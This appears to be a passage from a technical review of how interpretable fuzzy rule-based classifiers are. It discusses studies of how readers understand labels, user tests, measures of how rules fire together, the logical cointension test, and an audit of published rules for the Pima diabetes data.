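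The answers differed, so Liu and Mendel represented each expression by an interval type-2 fuzzy set, which assigns a range of membership degrees to each value. Suppose one engineer's degree of High rises from 0 to 1 between 110 and 120 °C, and another's between 120 and 130 °C. At 120 °C, the degree of High can then be anything from 0 to 1, which makes the word uninformative. Before building the sets, Liu and Mendel removed outliers and intervals that overlapped too little with the others, so the sets understate how much the original group disagreed.

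Other fuzzy logic researchers have interviewed users about single words. Razak and colleagues mention interviews in which Balázs and Kóczy asked people to define fuzzy sets for "hot".

Psychologists have studied the same question with expressions of probability. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) derived a membership function for each person and each term, such as "doubtful" or "likely". They showed people pairs of probabilities as areas on spinners and asked which one a term described better, and by how much. Each person's functions were stable, but they differed greatly between people. A fuzzy set for High may therefore reliably capture what one engineer means by the word but not what a colleague means.

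Official definitions do not remove the differences in how readers interpret labels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people sentences from one of the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers deviated from the definitions even when people could see them, and they varied with people's views on climate change.

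*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers generally placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the term.

These results may not fully apply to a label like "High temperature" in a dye works, where colleagues share equipment and habits. Still, they suggest that listing the trapezoids in an appendix will not be enough, and that the numbers should appear in the rule itself, as in "temperature is High (from 115 °C, fully from 125 °C)".

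Even expert definitions can surprise a reader. In the beer tree of Fernández and colleagues, experts defined Medium-high bitterness as a triangle that peaks at 40 International Bittering Units and falls to zero at 250, where High reaches its peak. A beer with 100 units, which most drinkers would find very bitter, is therefore Medium-high to degree 0.71 and High only to degree 0.29. The partition is strong and its labels are in the right order, but a beer is mainly High only above 145 units, and few beers are that bitter.

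### What readers prefer

Studies with readers measure at least three things: which rules readers prefer, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they notice when it is wrong. Most studies of fuzzy rules measure preference, which is the easiest to ask about.

*Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez, 2009) reports a web poll evaluating the most common interpretability indexes. The answers at first seemed to have nothing in common, but a closer comparison revealed some typical user profiles. The researchers concluded that no fixed numerical index will win general acceptance, and that an index must adapt to the problem and the user's own criteria. A follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, arranges the aspects of interpretability in a hierarchy that accounts for the user's preferences.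 Such an index can predict what a particular user will like, but it can't show which of two users understands the model better.

Participants in the web poll were also more confident when they ranked systems than when they scored them, so Razak and colleagues asked for rankings. At a conference on fuzzy systems in 2017, they gave 25 participants cards showing the structure, fuzzy sets and rules of each of three designs for their iris classifier. One design was a single list of rules. The other two split the rules among three small systems with two inputs each. In the parallel design, two of the small systems feed into the third, and in the serial design, each passes its result to the next. Participants ranked versions with two and with three labels per measurement.

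| Design | Rules (2 labels) | Ranked most interpretable | Rules (3 labels) | Ranked most interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single list | 16 | 5 people | 81 | 5 people |
| Parallel | 12 | 19 people | 27 | 18 people |
| Serial | 12 | 2 people | 27 | 4 people |

The columns add up to more than 25 because of ties. The number of rules evidently did not determine the rankings. The parallel and serial designs both have 27 rules, yet nearly everyone who chose between them preferred the parallel one. Five people ranked the single list of 81 rules first, while four ranked the serial design first, although the long list also came last more often.

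Razak and colleagues also asked how complex each design would be to create. Participants who found the single list more interpretable also tended to think it simpler to create, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.41. The correlations for the other two designs were weaker and not statistically significant, which may reflect the small sample. All the participants had experience with fuzzy systems, and none were asked to classify a flower, so the rankings show what these experts find appealing. A botanist might rank the designs differently.

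Pontoizeau and colleagues tested the published criteria with users. Meeting some of them clearly improved interpretability in practical applications, while others mattered less than expected. According to the *FuzzIC* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, their FuzzIC tool applies up to 20 criteria, including normality and coverage, to fuzzy sets, linguistic variables, single rules and whole rule bases. It combines the results into a global score, shows what lowers that score, and compares several rule bases side by side.

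Users of FuzzIC can switch criteria off, add their own, change the similarity measure and the operators, and choose how to combine the results, so two global scores are comparable only if the settings were the same. If some criteria hardly affect readers, a score that counted them all equally would also improve with changes that nobody notices. The program's input is a file of sets and rules, with an optional data set, and doesn't include what people mean by the words. For example, the two partitions of body temperature, under which a patient at 39 °C was either fully High or fully Normal, would score equally well on normality and coverage.

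People who might use a system in their work can judge whether its statements are relevant. In what they call a pilot study, reported in *How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?*, Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues (2026) asked respondents to assess fuzzy descriptions that relate, in words, features of patients' voices to mental states in bipolar disorder or depression. Three quarters of the respondents agreed that the descriptions addressed important aspects of the clinical problem, and 91.7% agreed that further descriptions would help psychiatrists in daily care. They were more critical of the descriptions' clarity and the evidence behind them. The percentages would fit a group as small as twelve, with nine and eleven people agreeing.

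Stepin and colleagues ran two surveys on explanations of what would have to change for a classifier to choose another class. Some of these explanations use labels and others use exact numbers. For example, a brewer might read in a verbal explanation that a lager would count as an IPA if its bitterness were Medium-high. The brewer can't tell from the label that, in the beer partition, Medium-high becomes the best fit at about 33.4 units. Stepin and colleagues warn that such verbal explanations can be uninformative or misleading.

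Stepin and colleagues propose a measure that estimates how complex an explanation will seem. It correlated well with how informative, relevant and readable participants found the explanations. They hope to use it to guide evolutionary algorithms that design fuzzy models. Such an algorithm would select for explanations that people rate highly, whether or not these help anyone predict the classifier's decisions.

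### Predicting the output and believing the rule

Bodenhofer and Bauer's standard is that people should be able to estimate a system's behaviour from its rules. A direct test would give readers the rules and some new cases and ask them to predict the model's output. Neither Razak and colleagues nor Fernández and colleagues did this.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which people solved problems with several kinds of crisp model. Decision tables did best on accuracy, speed and confidence, and participants found them easiest to use. Larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. So fewer rules help readers work out the output, but the layout matters too. A set of fuzzy rules may be easier to use as a table than as a list of sentences.

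In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) asked crowd workers which of two crisp rules was more plausible. Across about 3,000 judgments, the workers showed no strong preference for shorter rules and, in some domains, a weak preference for longer ones.

They relate this to biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. At the dye works, "IF temperature is High and acidity is Low THEN Faulty" might seem more believable than the same rule without acidity, because the extra detail makes it sound more like a description of a bad batch. Yet if the shorter rule is true without exception, the longer one adds no information.

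Designers of fuzzy rule bases usually minimise the number of conditions. This probably makes the rules easier to apply but, given these results, may make them less persuasive, so a designer who wants users to accept the model may have a reason to add conditions. Labels could make the added conditions even more persuasive, since "acidity is Low" suggests a familiar situation more readily than "pH is above 6.8". But the crowd workers judged crisp rules, so whether labels have this effect is unknown.

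### Finding the model's errors

Fernández and colleagues asked 26 researchers from the fuzzy-systems community whether individual decisions of their beer tree were correct. All had a postgraduate degree, and 20 had a doctorate. The participants saw the beer's measurements, a drawing of the tree with the membership degrees along the active paths, a summary of what is typical of each style, and an explanation in words.

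Half of the participants, chosen at random, received an extended explanation that also compared the decision with the summary. For example, it might add that stout usually has a Brown or Black colour but that a Session strength is unusual for it. Each participant judged four decisions, two right and two wrong. In each pair, the tree's choice had a wide lead over the other styles in one decision and a narrow lead over a second style in the other. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published shares.

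| Tree's decision | Explanation | "Correct" | "Doubtful" | "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | plain | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, clear | extended | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, close | plain | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Right, close | extended | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong, clear | plain | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong, clear | extended | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong, close | plain | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong, close | extended | 8 | 2 | 3 |

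Participants accepted 32 of the 52 wrong decisions they saw (62%) and rejected only seven. They accepted the correct but close decision 15 times out of 26 (58%). Apart from the one clear and correct case, they were about as likely to accept a wrong decision as a right one.

Participants rejected five of 26 wrong decisions with the extended explanation and two of 26 with the plain one. Fernández and colleagues conclude that the extended explanations helped people detect errors, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. On the right decisions, both groups answered "correct" 20 times out of 26. Participants also took longer with the extended explanation, about 76 seconds per decision compared with 51.

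The way the program builds its summaries may have limited their usefulness. It counts a label as typical of a style if the label accounts for more than a fifth of the total importance of all labels in the tree's rules for that style. It calculates importance from how strongly the rules fire on a separate set of beers, without checking those beers' true styles. "Usual for this family" therefore means usual for the beers that the tree's rules match with that family. A reader can notice an untypical decision by the tree, but if the tree regularly mistakes one style for another, the mistake will look usual.

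The low detection rate doesn't prove that the participants misunderstood the rules. In the clear but wrong case, the tree's rules strongly favoured the wrong style, so someone who followed them perfectly would reach the same wrong answer. To reject it, a reader needs knowledge from outside the model, such as a brewer's experience, but these participants were experts in fuzzy systems. Some errors may also be impossible to detect from the three measurements, if a beer of one style has the colour, bitterness and strength of another. A test with brewers would show how much domain knowledge helps, and separately asking readers to predict the tree's decision would show whether they follow the rules.

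The study bears on Hüllermeier's objections because it shows that readers can't always check even a well-designed model. Experts supplied the fuzzy sets, which formed a strong partition, and the model used only three features. The readers knew the technique and could see every membership degree, yet they mostly accepted the tree's errors. The study can't support Hüllermeier's stronger claim that fuzzy models are no more interpretable than others, because it included no other kind of model.

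Of the 26 participants, 17 agreed that the information had been useful for the task, six were neutral and three disagreed.

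## Checking a learned rule base

The participants in the beer study missed most of the tree's errors, so designers can't rely on readers to find the faults in a learned rule base. A computer finds many of these faults more easily if the examiner has the complete model and a sample of cases, preferably ones not used in training.

### An order for the checks

Some checks depend on others. In *Social Network Analysis of Co-fired Fuzzy Rules*, Alonso, Pancho and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly the rules interact, and assume that an expert has already approved the match between labels and fuzzy sets. Without that approval, a rule base could score well even if nobody would call its High temperatures high. It is sensible to check the labels first and leave tests with people until last, because people's time is the most expensive.

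| Step | What the examiner does | What a failure reveals | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Partitions | plots the fuzzy sets over the data, next to thresholds that people in the field use | labels that overlap, leave gaps or lie in an unexpected place | whether other readers share the examiner's idea of the words |
| 2. Movement | compares the sets before and after training, for instance with GM3M | labels that training has redefined | whether the original sets were right |
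| 3. Coverage | records the strongest rule for each case | decisions that no rule fits well | cases missing from the sample |
| 4. Co-firing | counts and draws the rules that fire together | decisions that depend on comparing rules | what the words mean |
| 5. Text and decision | repeats the decisions from the printed rules and tests the rules as logic | hidden weights and interactions | what the words mean |
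| 6. People | asks future users to predict decisions and find errors | misunderstandings that no program can detect | how other users would do |

### Whether any rule fits a case

A simple test of the completeness that Alonso and colleagues ask for is to run the sample through the classifier and count the cases in which no rule reaches a firing strength of 0.5. *FINGRAMS* (Pancho, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) uses a lower threshold, counting a rule as covering a case if it fires at about 0.1 or more. It also reports the average firing strength of the winning rule over all cases.

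The average strength of the winning rule can differ between rule bases that are equally accurate. For a data set of 683 breast tumours, Alonso and colleagues derived 35 rules with a fuzzy decision tree and then simplified them to nine. Both versions were about 95% accurate on the test cases, but the average rose from 0.73 to 0.85, so the nine rules described the typical patient better.

The average can also show that a paper has left out a detail. Pancho and colleagues classify irises by two measurements, with one rule for each of the nine combinations of labels. The partitions are strong, so if each rule took the minimum of its two membership degrees, the strongest rule would always reach at least 0.5. The reported average is 0.476, so the calculation must have involved something else, such as the product or a rule weight.

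A sample can't show how the rules handle cases it doesn't contain. In another example, Pancho and colleagues estimate the length of the power lines in Spanish villages from the population and a measure of distance. One of their ten rules doesn't fire for any of the 396 villages, and deleting it leaves the error unchanged. But it is the only rule for villages with a Very high population and a High distance. After the deletion, no rule would fire for a village that fully matched both labels. Pancho and colleagues warn that a rule that seems unimportant may be essential for rare events, such as a failure in a nuclear reactor.

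### Counting the rules that fire together

For the fourth step, the simplest measure is the average number of fired rules, which Pancho and colleagues calculate with the same bar of 0.1:

AFR = (total number of rules that fire at 0.1 or more, counted over all cases) / (number of cases)

The bar affects the result. When a rule decides a case in the three-rule classifier at a strength of 0.016, AFR doesn't count it.

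To measure how often two particular rules fire together, Pancho and colleagues adapt a formula that bibliometricians use for pairs of papers that other papers cite together:

mᵢⱼ = (cases in which rules i and j both fire) / √(cases in which i fires × cases in which j fires)

The value is 0 if the rules never fire together and 1 if they always do. The co-firing index, COFCI, combines these values for the whole rule base. With Pᵢ for the number of conditions in rule i, it is

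CI = sum over all i ≠ j of (Pᵢ + Pⱼ) × mᵢⱼ

COFCI = 1 − √(CI / MaxThr), or 0 if CI exceeds MaxThr

MaxThr is a number that the designer chooses. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order.

Suppose the dye works applies its short list of rules, with sound labels, to 100 batches. The Faulty rule has two conditions and fires for 20 batches. The two Acceptable rules have one condition each, and each fires for 80 batches. The Faulty rule fires together with each Acceptable rule in 5 batches, and the two Acceptable rules fire together in 70.

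- AFR = (20 + 80 + 80)/100 = 1.8
- m = 5/√(20 × 80) = 0.125 for Faulty with either of the others, and 70/80 = 0.875 for the two Acceptable rules
- CI = 2 × (3 × 0.125 + 3 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.875) = 5

COFCI is 0.98 with MaxThr at 10,000 and 0.5 with MaxThr at 20. More than two thirds of CI comes from the two rules for Acceptable, which agree with each other. A reader can easily follow two reasons for the same class, but the formula counts them as if they conflicted.

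Alonso and colleagues calculated the index for six classifiers of the breast tumours. The accuracy and AFR in the table are for the quarter of the cases they held back for testing.

| Classifier | Rules | Accuracy | AFR | COFCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules derived from single training cases | 195 | 0.830 | 6.3 | 0 |
| The same, simplified | 23 | 0.918 | 3.0 | 0.675 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 35 | 0.947 | 3.0 | 0.510 |
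| The same, simplified | 9 | 0.953 | 1.6 | 0.880 |
| Three of the nine rules | 3 | 0.930 | 1.2 | 0.960 |
| Two of the three merged | 2 | 0.918 | 1.1 | 0.969 |

The first simplification of the tree made it both shorter and slightly more accurate. Cutting the rules from nine to two raised the index again but increased the errors from about 8 to 14 among 171 patients. The index doesn't show whether the extra errors are false alarms or missed cancers, and the results come from a single random split of the data.

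The choice of MaxThr also makes it hard to compare scores between papers. Alonso and colleagues recommend setting it to at least 1,000 times the product of the numbers of classes, features and training cases, which is about 9.2 million here, but they used 10,000. With the recommended value, the decision tree's 35 rules would score 0.98 instead of 0.51. Even the 195 rules, which they call not interpretable at all, would score at least 0.73.

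### Drawing the rules as a network

A single number doesn't tell a designer which rules to look at. Pancho and colleagues therefore draw a fuzzy inference-gram, or fingram, a network in which every rule is a circle and every pair of rules that fire together has a link. The drawing takes three steps:

1. The program calculates mᵢⱼ for every pair of rules and uses it as the strength of the link.
2. An algorithm called Pathfinder removes a link if another route connects the same two rules through links that are all stronger.
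3. A layout algorithm places the circles so that the most strongly connected rules tend to be near the centre.

Pathfinder prunes the links between the nine iris rules from 20 to eight. For example, it removes the direct link between rules 1 and 4, which has a strength of 0.715, because the route through rules 2 and 5 has stronger links (0.743, 0.763 and 0.794). Deleting every link below a fixed strength works less well because it cuts some groups of rules off from the rest.

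The size of a circle shows how many cases the rule covers, and its border shows the number of conditions. In a classifier, its colour stands for the class. Green links connect rules for the same class and red links connect rules for different classes. An examiner who is looking only for conflicts can remove the green links before pruning. Each circle also contains a figure for the rule's "goodness":

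G = (firing strength on cases of the rule's class − firing strength on other cases) / total firing strength

A G of 1 means that the rule fires only for cases of its own class, and −1 means that it never fires for them. G can show that a rule is misleading when read as a statement. In a classifier with 24 rules for three kinds of wine, one rule for the third kind covers 69% of the wines but has a G of −0.83, because only about 8% of its firing strength falls on wines of that kind. A reader who believed this rule would usually be wrong, and the classifier presumably works only because other rules tend to fire more strongly.

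Fingrams can also reveal conflicts that are hard to see in the text of the rules. In the model of the Spanish villages, one rule gives an Average length and another a High length. Both fire for exactly the same villages, about six of them, and have a link of 1, although their different labels for distance suggest that they cover different villages. Pancho and colleagues deleted the rule with the lower G, and the mean squared error fell from 130,046 to 125,511.

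For the irises, they used the drawing to shorten the list of rules. Merging rules with the same conclusion reduced nine rules to five and left the number of errors at 48 out of 150. Deleting one of the five lowered the errors to 47, and deleting a different one instead raised them to 51. These differences are tiny, and the program had learned the rules from the same flowers, so the figures don't show which list would do better on new ones.

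A doctoral thesis on the method, *Diseño y analisis de sistemas fuzzy apoyados en técnicas de análisis*, distinguishes this global view of a whole data set from a local view. The global drawing helps the designer most, but someone questioning a particular decision needs to know which rules fired for that case.

### Testing the rules as logic

The fifth step checks whether the printed rules reproduce the classifier's decisions. The simplest way is to enter only the printed rules, fuzzy sets and operators into a new program and count how often it assigns a different class from the trained classifier. If the classifier uses weights that aren't printed, this count would show how often leaving them out changes the decision.

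A second method tests whether a reader can reason with the rules. Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, measure the cointension between a reader's understanding and the model. Nobody can write down everything that a reader associates with the words. They therefore test only properties that any reader would expect, which they call the "logical view". The rules look like logical propositions, so they should obey the basic laws of logic. The test has four steps:

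1. Treat each condition as a proposition that is simply true or false.
2. Minimise the rules, which means finding a shorter list that is logically equivalent.
3. Run the original and the minimised rules as fuzzy classifiers on the same cases.
4. Compare their performance.

If two rule lists that mean the same thing to a reader perform about equally well, the reader can safely reason with the rules as logic. A large gap in performance means that the model behaves differently depending on which list it uses.

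Suppose the dye works has three unweighted rules:

- IF temperature is High and concentration is Medium THEN Faulty
- IF temperature is High and concentration is High THEN Faulty
- IF temperature is Medium THEN Acceptable

In logic, the first two rules are equivalent to "IF temperature is High and concentration is at least Medium THEN Faulty". With the engineer's sets, a batch at 121 °C with a concentration of 3.5% has a temperature that is High to degree 0.6 and Medium to degree 0.4, and a concentration that is Medium and High to degree 0.5 each. Under the product, both original rules for Faulty fire at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The third rule fires at 0.4, so the batch is Acceptable if the winning rule decides. The merged rule fires at 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and makes the batch Faulty.

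At this concentration, the two lists disagree between 120 and about 121.7 °C. If few batches fall into that range, the lists will have almost the same accuracy and the rule base will pass. With the minimum instead of the product, the lists always agree. The result therefore depends on the operators as well as the rules. A stricter test would count the cases that the two lists classify differently, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy.

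Mencar and colleagues applied the test to existing classifiers that different methods had learned from a benchmark data set. Some failed even though they met the structural criteria for interpretability, such as short rules and well-formed partitions. A reader who simplified the rules of these classifiers would have changed their decisions. In *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar used the same approach on classifiers that predict the course of immunoglobulin A nephropathy, a kidney disease. These classifiers were also highly interpretable by structural measures, and the test added an assessment that accounts for the whole inference procedure.

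Designers can aim to pass the test from the start. *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011) extracts rules from data and then shortens them with Espresso, a program for minimising Boolean expressions. It reports good accuracy and rule bases simple enough to read. *A preliminary study to apply the Quine McCluskey algorithm* (Jara, Gonzalez and Perez, 2020) also minimises learned fuzzy rules by a classical logical method, but its purpose is to shorten the list without greatly changing the accuracy. A rule base that can be shortened this way has in effect passed the test.

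An index of how well a rule base satisfies logical laws can also guide an evolutionary algorithm. Cannone, Alonso and Magdalena (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Interpretability Indexes through Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, compared this logical view index with the average number of fired rules. Minimising the number of fired rules also lowered the logical index, but minimising the logical index did not lower the number of fired rules. This is probably because rules that seldom fire together behave almost like crisp rules, which obey logic. But rules that often fire together can also be logically sound. For example, the ten rules that reject a batch if any impurity is High are sound even if all ten fire at once.

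Although the test is connected with cointension, it can't detect a misplaced label, because the original and minimised versions use the same fuzzy sets. For example, a partition that classes a body temperature of 39 °C as Normal does so in both.

### Software for the checks

GUAJE, a free Java program, covers most of the fourth step. It learns and simplifies rule bases, and draws fingrams using the graph-drawing program Graphviz. Alonso, Pancho and their colleagues used it for the examples in their 2013 papers, so a new user should first check that it still runs.

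An examiner can rebuild the sets behind labels such as Low and High with Ex-Fuzzy, a Python library that also trains rules with a genetic algorithm. FuzzIC, by Pontoizeau and colleagues, can help with the first step. The logical test needs a Boolean minimiser such as Espresso and a short script to run the two rule bases.

### An audit of six rules for diabetes

The six rules that Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues print for the Pima diabetes data can be audited because the data are public. The data describe 768 women of Pima heritage in Arizona by eight features. Five rules lead to "not diabetic", and the other leads to "diabetic" if glucose is High.

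The class names also need checking. The data come from a 1988 paper by Smith and colleagues on forecasting the onset of diabetes, and the women in the positive class developed the disease within five years. A doctor who read "diabetic" as a current diagnosis would misunderstand what the rules predict.

In the label High glucose, "glucose" means blood glucose two hours after a sugary test drink, and doctors usually count a value below 140 mg/dL as normal. In the public file, the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles are about 95, 109, 125 and 147, and the median is 117. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues probably misprinted their recipe for the sets, so the table gives three plausible versions. In the first, High continues to the top of the scale instead of ending at the 80th percentile.

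| Version | High begins | High fits best from | High is full from | Degree of High at 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed trapezoids, High extended | 109 | 120 | 125 | 1 |
| Same trapezoids, five percentiles | 117 | 137 | 147 | 0.73 |
| Ex-Fuzzy default | 125 | 136 | 147 | 0.64 |

In all three versions, a value of 139, which is normal, counts mainly as High. The label means "high among these women", who come from a population with a very high rate of diabetes. The rule may still forecast well, since a value of 130 can be an early warning, but a doctor would probably not expect the rule to cover a woman with a normal value.

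If High ended at 147, as printed, the only rule for diabetes would not apply to the women with the highest glucose, among whom the disease is most common. The classifier could then hardly have reached 73.25% accuracy, which is further evidence of a misprint. The second step, movement, is trivial here because the sets stay fixed during training.

Insulin is a more serious problem. In the public file, 374 of the 768 insulin values and 227 of the skin thickness values are 0. A patient can't have a skin fold of 0 mm, and these zeros stand for missing measurements. Since almost half of the insulin values are 0, the 20th and 40th percentiles are also 0. This puts all the corners of Low at 0, both in the printed recipe and in the Ex-Fuzzy default, so Low covers no value other than 0. With the five percentiles, membership in Low falls to 0 at the median of 30.5, and only about ten women with a real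 measurement lie below that. "Insulin is Low" would therefore almost always mean that nobody had measured the insulin.

This finding depends on what Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues did with the zeros. They list 768 cases, so they kept the incomplete ones, and they do not mention replacing missing values. If they replaced the zeros with the median of the measured values, nearly half of the women would share one value in the middle of the scale, and "insulin is Medium" would largely mean "not measured". Low would mean low insulin only if they calculated the percentiles from the measured values alone.

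One of the six rules gives "not diabetic" if blood pressure is High and insulin is Low. A doctor might find the first condition surprising, because high blood pressure often accompanies type 2 diabetes. Low insulin after a sugary drink can be a sign that the body responds well to insulin, which could explain the rule, but not if Low means "not measured". In the public file, about 37% of the women without an insulin value developed diabetes, compared with about 33% of the others, so a missing value is no reason to predict "not diabetic".

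"Blood pressure is High" doesn't mean what a doctor would expect either. The feature is diastolic pressure, the lower of the two usual readings, and its 80th percentile is about 82 mm Hg, so the label reaches full membership well below 90 mm Hg, the traditional limit for hypertension. In plain terms, the rule predicts no diabetes for a woman whose blood pressure is in the upper part of the sample and whose insulin is unknown. It probably does little more than predict the more common class.

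The rule can still change a decision. Suppose a woman has a glucose level of 138 and a diastolic pressure of 90, and no other rule fires. With the Ex-Fuzzy default sets, her glucose is High to degree 0.59. If nobody has measured her insulin and the program counts 0 as fully Low, the blood-pressure rule fires at 1 and the printed rules give "not diabetic". If a test then shows an insulin level of 125, that rule no longer fires and the prediction becomes "diabetic", even though 125 is an ordinary level.

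Whether and how strongly a rule can fire also depends on how the program computes membership. The printed formula for the trapezoid gives degree 0 at the left corner. Taken literally, it would leave Low insulin with no members, and the rule that uses it could never fire. The rule about Low skin thickness and Medium insulin can fire at full strength only if the program treats an insulin value of 0 as Medium. This is because only a missing skin measurement is fully Low, and every woman without a skin value also lacks an insulin value.

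For the third step, an examiner would count how many of the 768 women have values that fire no rule, since the rules don't cover some combinations. For the fourth step, a fingram could have a red link between the glucose rule and each of the other five, because glucose appears in no other rule and any of them can fire along with it. The drawing would show how often they fire together, but not that Low insulin stands for a missing test.

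The logical test would not reveal it either. None of the five rules for "not diabetic" contains another, and merging can't shorten the list, so minimisation leaves the rules unchanged and the classifier would pass without a real test. *Multi-objective design of highly interpretable fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Cannone, Alonso and Magdalena, 2011) used the logical view index, along with accuracy and readability, to design classifiers for the same data. These goals don't account for the missing values either.

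The single crisp rule "diabetic if glucose is above 127, otherwise not" classifies 565 of the 768 women correctly, or 73.6%, about the same as the fuzzy classifier's 73.25%. The crisp rule's figure is slightly optimistic because its threshold was chosen as the best one for the same data. A linear model reached 77.66% in the experiments of Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, so features other than glucose do contain useful information, but the five rules seem to capture little of it.

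For the last step, the examiner could ask several diabetes specialists which glucose values they would call High and what they would infer from "insulin is Low", then have them predict the classifier's decision for a few women, including one without an insulin value. Their answers would show whether the labels mislead them, and the examiner would have to find out how the classifier handles the missing value.
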